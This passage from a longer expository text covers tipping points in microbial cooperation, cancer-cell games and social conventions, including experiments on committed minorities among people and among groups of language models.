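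Sanchez and Gore followed sixty mixed yeast cultures for five days and found that they traced spirals on a plot of density against the producers' share. When a culture is thin, producers grow faster because they keep 1% of the glucose they make. As they multiply, glucose accumulates and favours the non-producers, whose spread leaves fewer cells to make glucose. The resource games have a similar feedback, but here the swings shrank, and the cultures approached a mixture with 57,800 cells per microlitre, of which only 8.6% were producers.

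Other mixed cultures started at too low a density and died out, even as the producers' share of the population rose. Someone who tracked only that share would have concluded that cooperation was succeeding.

Non-producers therefore did not cause a collapse by themselves and hardly reduced the total number of cells, but they made the population much easier to destroy. When Sanchez and Gore diluted six producer cultures and six mixed cultures 32,000-fold on a single day, all the producer cultures recovered and all the mixed cultures went extinct. Across ten shock strengths, mixed cultures could withstand a disturbance only about a fifth as strong as producer cultures could. The mixed cultures contained some 5,000 producers per microlitre instead of 59,600, so the same dilution left far fewer producers to restart the supply of glucose.

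The speed of change also mattered. Five of the six mixed cultures died when the daily dilution jumped from 667-fold to 1,739-fold, but all six survived when it was first raised to 1,333-fold for ten days. A stable mixture existed at 1,739-fold, but the sudden jump left the culture outside its basin of attraction, an example of rate-induced tipping. Producer cultures survived both schedules.

In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017) engineered bacteria that share a compound protecting them from a lethal stress. They found that a population crash caused by non-producers can help producers survive when space is limited, probably because the crash leaves small separate groups, some of which contain mostly producers.

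### Warning signs before a collapse

As dilution increases, the stable density of a producer culture falls and the minimum density needed for survival rises, until the two meet at a fold and the culture collapses. Lei Dai, Daan Vorselen, Kirill Korolev and Gore mapped both densities in 2012 and looked for signs that the fold was near. Kardar (2013), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, recommended their study to other physicists.

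As the cultures approached the fold, their density fluctuated more widely, and each fluctuation lasted longer. The team also added salt, which harms yeast. Physics World reports that at higher dilutions the salt caused a larger temporary drop in density and a longer recovery, and that it could wipe out cultures well short of the tipping point.

These signs follow from the standard equation for a fold, dx/dt = μ − x². Near the stable state √μ, a small disturbance shrinks at the rate 2√μ, which falls to zero at the threshold. Recovery therefore slows, and the effects of repeated random shocks accumulate, making the variance of x proportional to 1/√μ. When μ falls from 1 to 0.01, the recovery time rises from 0.5 to 5 units, typical fluctuations become about three times as large, and the correlation between measurements one unit apart rises from 0.14 to 0.82.

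The signs appear only if stability weakens before the collapse, so they give no warning of a single large shock or of a rapid change such as Sanchez and Gore's jump to 1,739-fold dilution.

False alarms are also possible, because recovery slows before gradual transitions too. In dx/dt = x(μ − x), disturbances of the state x = μ shrink at the rate μ, so recovery slows as μ falls to zero, but x declines smoothly. Larger and longer fluctuations indicate that stability is weakening, but not whether a jump will follow.

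The reliability of the warning signs also depends on what is driving the change. In later experiments by Dai's group, the signs appeared before collapse both when the death rate rose and when nutrients ran low, but their performance varied. The signs reflect how fast a population recovers from small disturbances, while its survival depends on how far it is from the edge of its basin of attraction, and different drivers may affect these two quantities differently.

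Outside the laboratory, the main obstacle is a lack of data. Researchers can run many identical yeast cultures side by side, but a fishery has only one history. Hastings and colleagues note that many proposed methods need longer and better records than ecologists have. The shortage gets worse near the threshold, where successive measurements resemble each other. In the example above, a record of 100 time units provides about 100 independent observations at μ = 1 but only about 10 at μ = 0.01.

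### Tumour cells that stop producing a growth factor

Many cancer cells release growth factors, proteins that make nearby cells divide. In *Collapse of Intra-Tumor Cooperation Induced by Engineered Defector Cells*, Archetti (2021) tested whether cells lacking the gene for such a factor could spread among producers and slow the growth of the whole culture. The aim is to use natural selection against the tumour by having these cells displace the producers it depends on.

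Archetti used four cancer cell lines and started each culture with 200,000 cells, 1% of them non-producers. The cultures went through 12 rounds of growth and transfer to fresh medium containing 2%, 5% or 10% serum. Serum contains growth factors, so cells gain less from making their own when there is more serum.

| Cell line and growth factor | Cost/benefit ratio | 2% serum | 5% serum | 10% serum |
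|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myeloma, IL6 | 0.33 | Coexistence | Non-producers take over | Non-producers take over |
| Pancreatic tumour, IGF2 | 0.28 | Producers resist invasion | Coexistence | Non-producers take over |
| Lung cancer, IL6 | 0.04 | Coexistence | Coexistence | Coexistence |
| Mesothelioma, PDGFD | 0.02 | Producers resist invasion | Producers resist invasion | Non-producers rise to 9% |

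Where non-producers took over, the final culture grew 50% to 72% more slowly than the initial one. Richer medium therefore led to slower growth, because it removed the producers' advantage, much as added glucose did in yeast.

To estimate the ratio, Archetti grew each type alone at 5% serum. When the medium contained all the growth factor the cells could use, non-producers had the benefit without the cost, so they grew faster than producers by the cost c. Without added factor, producers grew faster by the benefit minus the cost, so adding c to that difference gave the benefit b.

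At 5% serum, non-producers took over at a ratio of 0.33, coexisted with producers at 0.28 and 0.04, and failed to invade at 0.02. These results are consistent with a critical ratio above which producers die out, but they don't determine its value, because the cell lines may respond differently to growth factor. The costs used for the two lowest ratios also did not differ significantly from zero. The reported growth differences for the pancreatic cells imply a ratio nearer 0.20, unless added factor also made the producers grow about 50% faster.

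Archetti also raised the serum level in a stable mixture of the two types, then lowered it to a level where they had previously coexisted. The producers' share kept falling until they had almost disappeared.

Archetti's model explains this with an S-shaped benefit. The first few producers in a group add little, the next ones add a lot, and the rest add almost nothing. A producer's advantage is the average benefit of one more producer in its group of n cells, minus the cost c. If the S is very steep, this is the collective-risk dilemma again, with the cost/benefit ratio in place of c/r. For groups of six that need three producers, the fold lies at a ratio of 0.35. At a ratio of 0.28, the stable mixture has 55% producers and the boundary of its basin is at 27%. If more serum keeps the ratio above 0.35 long enough for producers to fall below 27%, they die out even if the old ratio is restored.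 Archetti's measurements do not determine the group size or the steepness of the S, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

For treatment to work, the tumour must need the growth factor, and making it must reduce a cell's fitness. The pancreatic cells came closest to meeting both conditions, but only in a dish. In a patient, surrounding healthy cells also supply growth factors.

### A measured payoff matrix

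Artem Kaznatcheev and colleagues (2019) measured all four payoffs of a game between two types of lung cancer cell, one sensitive to the drug alectinib and one resistant to it. They mixed the types in eight proportions, with and without the drug, and with and without fibroblasts, connective-tissue cells taken from tumours. They grew each combination in six wells and used fluorescent labels to track the growth of each type for five days.

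They then plotted each type's growth rate against the share of sensitive cells and fitted a straight line to each plot. The values at the ends of the two lines are the four payoffs. In the table, sensitive cells take the place of cooperators, so R is their growth rate among sensitive cells and S is their growth rate among resistant cells. T and P are the growth rates of resistant cells among sensitive cells and among resistant cells, respectively. All values are in per cent per hour.

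| Environment | R | S | T | P | B = S − P | C = R − T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug, no fibroblasts | 2.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.7 | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| Fibroblasts | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Drug | −1.0 | −1.3 | 4.3 | 2.3 | −3.6 | −5.3 |
| Drug and fibroblasts | 0.5 | −0.4 | 3.8 | 2.4 | −2.8 | −3.3 |

With fibroblasts and no drug, the rarer cell type grows faster, so the two types should coexist, with about 53% sensitive cells (plus or minus 14 points). In the other three environments, resistant cells outgrow sensitive cells at every proportion. The drug and the fibroblasts therefore change which game the cells play as well as the speed of selection.

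None of the four environments is a prisoner's dilemma, because P exceeds R in each, meaning that a population of resistant cells grows faster than one of sensitive cells. Resistance also carried no disadvantage without the drug. Some doctors pause treatment in the hope that sensitive cells will outcompete resistant ones, but this fails if resistant cells win even without the drug. A mouse study with alectinib, *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer* (2026), found no benefit from such adaptive schedules, although it did not test this game directly.

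With fibroblasts present, the drug changes the sign of B, so a threshold must lie between zero and the tested dose. If the payoffs shifted in proportion to the drug's strength, sensitive cells would decline gradually and vanish at about 15% of the full effect, but Kaznatcheev and colleagues tested only one dose. *Using spatial statistics to infer game-theoretic interactions in an agent-based model* (2025) reports that other researchers have since shown that drug concentration can change the game. It also notes that the assay takes many cultures and is hard to apply to patients. *A novel combination therapy for ER+ breast cancer suppresses drug resistance* (2026) extends the assay to three-dimensional cultures of breast cancer cells under two drugs and their combination.

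### When cells differ before any game begins

Tarnita and Traulsen object that the replicator equation assumes all types would grow equally fast without the game, which is often false for cells. They start from the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for competing species. Type i has nᵢ members and grows at the rate rᵢ when it is rare and alone, and each member of type j changes that rate by aᵢⱼ. With N for the total population, the share x of type 1 follows

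dx/dt = N x(1 − x) [(r₁ − r₂)/N + f₁ − f₂],

where f₁ and f₂ are the average payoffs computed from the table of aᵢⱼ. This reduces to the replicator equation, apart from its speed, only if r₁ = r₂ or if N grows without limit. Otherwise the shares depend on the size of the population, and no equation for the shares alone exists.

In their example, a₁₁ = −3, a₁₂ = −5, a₂₁ = 1 and a₂₂ = −4, ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. With r₂ = 1, type 2 alone reaches a density of 1/4, at which a rare member of type 1 grows at the rate r₁ − 5/4. Type 1, the "cooperators", therefore survives when r₁ exceeds 1.25. Its stable share is (4r₁ − 5)/(5r₁ − 2), which rises gradually from zero as r₁ increases and reaches 37.5% at r₁ = 2.

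The same effect could help to build games in which strategies beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If all three strategies grow equally fast alone, a population that starts with two of them loses one before the third can arrive. In another of Tarnita and Traulsen's examples, rock alone grows 2.5 times as fast as paper alone, so rock can persist beside paper until scissors appears.

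The objection is strongest against inferring the game from a description of the behaviour. Making a product that uses up a cell's resources but that others can use sounds like a prisoner's dilemma, and researchers expected invertase producers to lose. Directly measured growth rates, however, already include each type's own rate. In the example with r₁ = 2, an experimenter would find that rare type 1 cells outgrow type 2 by 0.75, and that rare type 2 cells outgrow type 1 by 1.67. These advantages define a snowdrift game, which correctly predicts coexistence. Measured payoffs give the wrong prediction only if the population's density later differs from its density during the measurement.

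Gore and his colleagues' yeast result holds in this sense, because rare producers do outgrow non-producers on sucrose. Tarnita and Traulsen attribute this to the producers' own growth advantage and reject the word "cooperation" for it. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) note in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* that non-producing yeast can also take up sucrose directly, which makes the word "cheater" doubtful too. In Sanchez and Gore's cultures, density determined which type gained, which confirms the objection to tracking shares alone, but their model already includes density. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* (2026) reports that density also limits coexistence in another yeast. Dai's cultures contained only producers, so the objection does not apply to them.

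Archetti's study is more open to confounding. The model gives producers and non-producers the same baseline growth and follows only their shares. But the pancreatic non-producers came from different mice than the producers and have nuclei of a different size, so part of their faster growth may not come from avoiding the cost of making the growth factor. The measured ratio of 0.28 may therefore not be a pure cost of cooperation. The irreversible shift was observed, so it doesn't depend on how that ratio is interpreted.

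Garjani, Dubbeldam and colleagues (2026), in *Which evolutionary game-theoretic model best captures NSCLC dynamics*, refitted the lung cancer data with Lotka–Volterra equations, which include population size. They took each type's growth rate and maximum density from the unmixed cultures and estimated from the mixed ones how strongly the types suppress each other. Three of the four outcomes matched those of the payoff matrix, but without drug or fibroblasts, a few sensitive cells survived in the refitted model instead of dying out. The matrix is least decisive in this condition because B is only slightly below zero.

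The refit is also uncertain. The predicted difference between the two drug-free environments depends on fibroblasts changing how strongly the types suppressed each other, but fibroblasts had no significant effect on this. Five days is too short to see either outcome. Repeatedly transferring mixed cultures to fresh medium for several weeks would show whether the sensitive cells persist.

Tarnita and Traulsen make an exception for human social behaviour, where they consider the replicator equation as suitable as the alternatives. People can switch strategies by copying each other, without any difference in birth rates.

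## Committed minorities and the switch from one convention to another

In the messaging game, a better standard died out if too few people started on it, because its users abandoned it when it gave them a lower payoff. But campaigners, employees under instruction or actors hired by an experimenter may keep using a standard, a word or a greeting whatever its payoff. Everyone else has to adapt to them, so their share of the population is a parameter with a critical threshold.

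### How large a minority a convention can withstand

Two people who both use the old convention earn a each, two who both use the new one earn b each, and a mismatched pair earns nothing. A share z of the population is *committed*, meaning that these people always use the new convention. The rest are flexible, and at first they all use the old one. If anyone may meet anyone, a flexible person earns (1 − z)a on average by keeping the old convention and zb by switching. The old convention therefore holds only while

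z < a/(a + b).

The threshold is 50% if both conventions pay the same and 25% if the new one pays three times as much.

Both values match the basin boundaries of the messaging game, since a committed user makes the new convention exactly as attractive as any other user does. A committed group smaller than the threshold still reduces the share of flexible people who must use the new convention before it spreads. With equal payoffs and 20% of the population committed, that share is 37.5%, because those flexible people and the committed group together make up the necessary 50% of the population.

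When z passes the threshold, all flexible people end up on the new convention, so the transition is discontinuous. It also shows hysteresis, because the new convention stays even if the committed people leave afterwards. To bring the old one back, a share b/(a + b) would have to commit to it, which is 75% if the new convention's payoff is three times the old one's.

### Judging a population from a few meetings

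This derivation assumes that flexible people know how common each convention is, but in practice they know only what happened in their last few meetings. Someone who happens to meet several committed people in a row may switch and then influence others.

Suppose each flexible person looks at three random others from time to time and adopts the convention that most of them use. If a share y of the whole population uses the new convention, at least two of the three use it with probability 3y² − 2y³. The share is steady when

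y = z + (1 − z)(3y² − 2y³).

Apart from y = 1, the solutions satisfy

z = y(1 − 2y) / [(1 − y)(1 + 2y)].

The right-hand side is largest at y = 1/4, where it equals 1/9. As long as fewer than 11% are committed, the new convention can stay below a quarter of the population, with a few uncommitted people adopting it and later switching back. Above 11%, that state disappears in a fold bifurcation and everyone ends up on the new convention. Larger samples give people a more accurate picture of the population, so the threshold rises towards 50%.

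In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) used a model of this kind to predict the outcome of an experiment. In each meeting one person speaks and the other listens. Speakers use the convention they heard most often in their last M turns as listeners. In the paper's simulations of 1,000 people, the threshold was 24.2% at M = 12 and 40% at M = 100. The calculation for samples of three also gives 24.2% when it is repeated for samples of 12, with ties broken by a coin toss.

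Payoffs and memory work together. Someone who compares average payoffs may switch after seeing the new convention in a minority of recent meetings, if it pays enough:

| Payoffs | Threshold if people know the true shares | Threshold if they remember 12 meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Old convention pays twice as much | 67% | about 43% |
| Both pay the same | 50% | about 24% |
| New convention pays twice as much | 33% | just under 10% |

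In some cases there is no threshold. If the new convention has three times the payoff of the old one and people look at only three others, a single user among the three makes it the better choice. While the new convention is rare, each user then leads about three others to adopt it. William Sandholm proved more generally in 2001 that when people look at k others and a/(a + b) is below 1/k, the new convention almost certainly takes over a large population from any fixed positive share, even with nobody committed to it. *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) cites this result.

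### Renaming a face

Centola and colleagues recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. Each group saw a picture of one face. In each round the website paired the members at random, and both partners typed a name for the face without seeing the other's choice. They gained $0.10 if the names matched and lost $0.10 if they didn't. Nobody knew the size of the group or had any incentive to agree with anyone but their current partner. Each group nevertheless settled on one name. Then confederates who had joined the group as ordinary players all began to type one alternative name and never changed.

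The groups formed five pairs, one with fewer than 25% confederates and one with at least 25%.

| Confederates | Groups | What the other members did |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 21% | 5 | 6% on average used the new name in the final round |
| 25% to 27% | 4 | 72% to 100% took up the new name |
| 31% | 1 | Everyone took up the new name |

In one pair, a single additional confederate separated failure from success.

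Both names paid the same, so the formula a/(a + b) gives a threshold of 50%. The experiment clearly rules that out for these groups, and it is also inconsistent with an earlier model in which 10% is enough. The memory model matched the results much better, and Centola and colleagues had estimated M = 12 from an earlier experiment on the same website. However, ten groups are too few to locate the threshold more precisely than between 21% and 25%. The sessions also lasted only 45 rounds on average, and in the model the outcome after so few rounds is uncertain for minorities between 20% and 30%.

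Support for the memory rule is weaker. With M between 9 and 13, the rule correctly predicted about 80% of individual choices, but many other rules would also predict most choices in a group where nearly everyone uses the same name.

### The rule of imitation

A model without memory also gives a threshold of 25%. In *Breaking co-existence*, Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) studied flexible people who adopt an option at a rate proportional to sᵠ, where s is the share of the population that uses it. If q is a whole number, this is equivalent to each person asking q random people and switching only if all of them use the other option. The options have no payoffs, so only their popularity matters.

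At a steady state where some people still use the old option, the total share y of the new one satisfies

z = y − y^q / (1 − y)^(q−1).

The largest value of the right-hand side is the committed share at which the old option collapses:

| Exponent q | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | No share is enough for full agreement |
| 1 | Any share above zero |
| 1.31 | 7% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 25% |
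| Very large | Close to 50% |

An exponent above 1 gives majorities more influence than their share of the population, which protects the established convention. Below 1, small minorities have disproportionate influence, so a few remaining users of the old option keep winning people back and there is no tipping point. At q = 0.5, for example, the two options split the population evenly if nobody is committed, and the new one settles at about 67% if 20% are committed to it.

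Estimates of the exponent q fall on both sides of 1. Kitching and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologist Bibb Latané that gave 0.24 and 0.46, and a study of competing languages that gave 1.31. If Latané's values applied to conventions, even a large committed group could not make a population unanimous.

They also analysed a coordination game in which a flexible person meets someone at random and, if that person uses the other strategy, copies it at a rate proportional to that strategy's average payoff. Without committed players, this rule gives the replicator equation, as does the rule of copying only better-paid strategies at a rate proportional to the payoff difference. With committed players, the two rules give different thresholds. If both conventions pay the same, the second rule gives the familiar 50%, because nobody copies a committed player who earns less. Under the first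 rule people sometimes do, and these converts win over others before they switch back, so the old convention collapses at z = 3 − 2√2, or about 17%. If the new convention pays three times as much, the threshold is 7% under the first rule and 25% under the second. A population can therefore follow the replicator equation when nobody is committed and still have a threshold that can't be worked out from the payoffs in that equation.

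In a finite population that copies like this, the committed side always wins eventually, because full agreement on its option is the only absorbing state. But for 100 people with q = 3 and few committed players, Kitching and colleagues calculate that this takes around 10⁵⁰ generations. When the committed share is above the threshold, the switch is quick.

### Groups that stay with a harmful norm

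Confederates lose nothing by breaking a convention, because the experimenter has hired them. In *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) asked whether a group can abandon a norm that has become harmful when its own members have to start the change.

Students played in 54 groups, mostly of 20 people. In each period the computer paired the members at random, and everyone chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and blue became the norm. In every later period, each person who still earned more from blue had some chance of starting to earn more from green, until nearly everyone did. All participants knew about this process, so they had no reason to think that others still liked blue. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was larger the more people in the group chose the other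 colour.

Let g be the gain from choosing the preferred colour, p the maximum penalty and f the share of others who choose green. Taking the penalty as proportional to the share choosing the other colour, someone who prefers green expects to lose p(1 − f)² by choosing green and pf² by choosing blue. Green is the better choice when g exceeds the difference, p(1 − 2f), which means

f > 1/2 − g/(2p).

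This is a/(a + b) again, with a = p − g and b = p + g. By changing the gain or the penalty, Andreoni and colleagues could set the threshold for each group in advance:

| Condition | Share choosing green at which green pays | Groups that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Higher gain from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |

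In the baseline groups, no more than 20% of members ever chose green at the same time, even when nearly all of them would have been better off if everybody had. The first people to choose green lose money whether the threshold is 30% or 43%, so the threshold alone doesn't explain the difference. The switch to green depends on whether enough people will accept that loss.

Andreoni and colleagues assume that each person expects deviating now to bring the change forward by some number of rounds, γ. Someone is willing to go first if (1 + γ)g exceeds p. At a threshold of 43%, they must believe that deviating saves more than six rounds, and at 30%, more than one and a half. Andreoni and colleagues estimated that γ has a mean of 1.73 and a standard deviation of 1.91. If γ is normally distributed, about 1% of people who prefer green would go first in the baseline and about 55% in the condition with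 the higher gain.

The model correctly predicted the result in 23 of these 24 groups, and it still predicted well when the researchers estimated its parameters from only half of the conditions. It predicts that groups almost always switch if the payoffs put the threshold below 35% and rarely switch if the threshold is higher. The 35% is thus the highest threshold that a group is likely to reach unaided, not the share of people who have to change. The experiment used thresholds of 23%, 30% and 43%, so its results alone show only that the cutoff lies between 30% and 43%.

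Most groups that could set their own penalties made change harder. People who still preferred blue chose high penalties early on. Later, members who preferred green also raised them, apparently to avoid the losses of a transition. They were especially likely to do so if they had just paid a large penalty.

Some groups switched convention at a threshold of 43% when the researchers changed what people expected of each other. Five of six groups switched after a poll in which members stated their preferred colour, and four of six switched when the instructions described how preferences had shifted in other groups. (VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a later summary by the same researchers, reports that ten of these twelve groups switched, not nine.) Payoffs were the same as in the baseline, so the payoff threshold cannot predict such cases without some measure of expectations.

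Other measures were less effective. Three of six groups switched when the groups were smaller, and three of six switched when there was a reward for the four people who had chosen the winning colour longest. The reward produced early movers in every group, but none of it went to the slightly more cautious people who had to follow them. Faster feedback helped in only one of six groups. It reduced the number of attempts to start a switch, probably because would-be leaders quickly saw that nearly everyone else was still choosing blue.

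Those who went first were on average more tolerant of risk and less inclined to conform, and men and women were about equally likely to go first. Most first movers would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue, even in groups where the change succeeded.

### Groups of language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, repeated the minority test with language models. Each group had 24 or 48 copies of the same model. In each round, two copies chose between two letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if not, and each prompt listed the outcomes of the last three or five meetings. Once a group agreed on a letter, the researchers added committed copies that always chose the other. The share needed to convert the group ranged from 2%, a single copy among 48, to 67%, a majority. Groups of one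 model abandoned one of the letters without any committed copies. Matching on either letter earned the same points, so the differences come from the models. Each model's groups tended towards one of the two letters, even where a single copy with no history showed no preference, and that letter was much harder to displace.

These numbers come from tests of four models from 2023 and 2024, with one type of prompt and meaningless letters. Pairing was always random, and a group counted as converted only if it switched within a limited time. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) extends the test to networks, with the committed copies in the best-connected, worst-connected or random positions.

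### Why 25% is not a general rule

Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025) found in *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* that change typically occurs when about 25% of people engage, with cases between 10% and 43%. They also found that tipping is not guaranteed. Centola and colleagues do not expect 25% to be universal.

Some of the percentages include only committed users of the new convention, while others include all its users. In the model with a memory of 12 meetings, the old convention collapses when 24% of the population is committed, but converts bring the total share using the new convention to 32% at that point. A survey would probably find the 32%, because it cannot easily distinguish committed users from those who will soon switch back. The thresholds in the colour experiment also refer to all users, so the 30% there is not directly comparable with the 25% in the naming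 experiment, which refers only to committed users.

Researchers also use different criteria for success. In their simulations, Centola and colleagues define the threshold as the smallest minority that converts everyone in at least 99% of runs, after an average of 1,000 meetings per person. The 2026 network study uses the share that succeeds in half of its runs. The threshold also depends heavily on the time allowed. In Centola and colleagues' model, even when half the population is committed, it has not converted everyone else after 20 rounds.

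The structure of contacts had a smaller effect in that model. When each of 1,000 people met only ten fixed neighbours, the threshold fell slightly but stayed above 20%.

People's motives may matter more. The 2021 study *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* models a population in which people differ in how much they care about others' payoffs. In the model, the same intervention can tip one population, hardly affect another and provoke a backlash in a third, depending on the mix of motives and the cost of the new behaviour. Conventions can also come to signal group membership. *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* reports a coordination experiment, run around the 2020 US elections, in which everyone had the same incentive to match. Ehret, Constantino and colleagues concluded from it that group identities can prevent an intervention from tipping a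 group towards a new norm.
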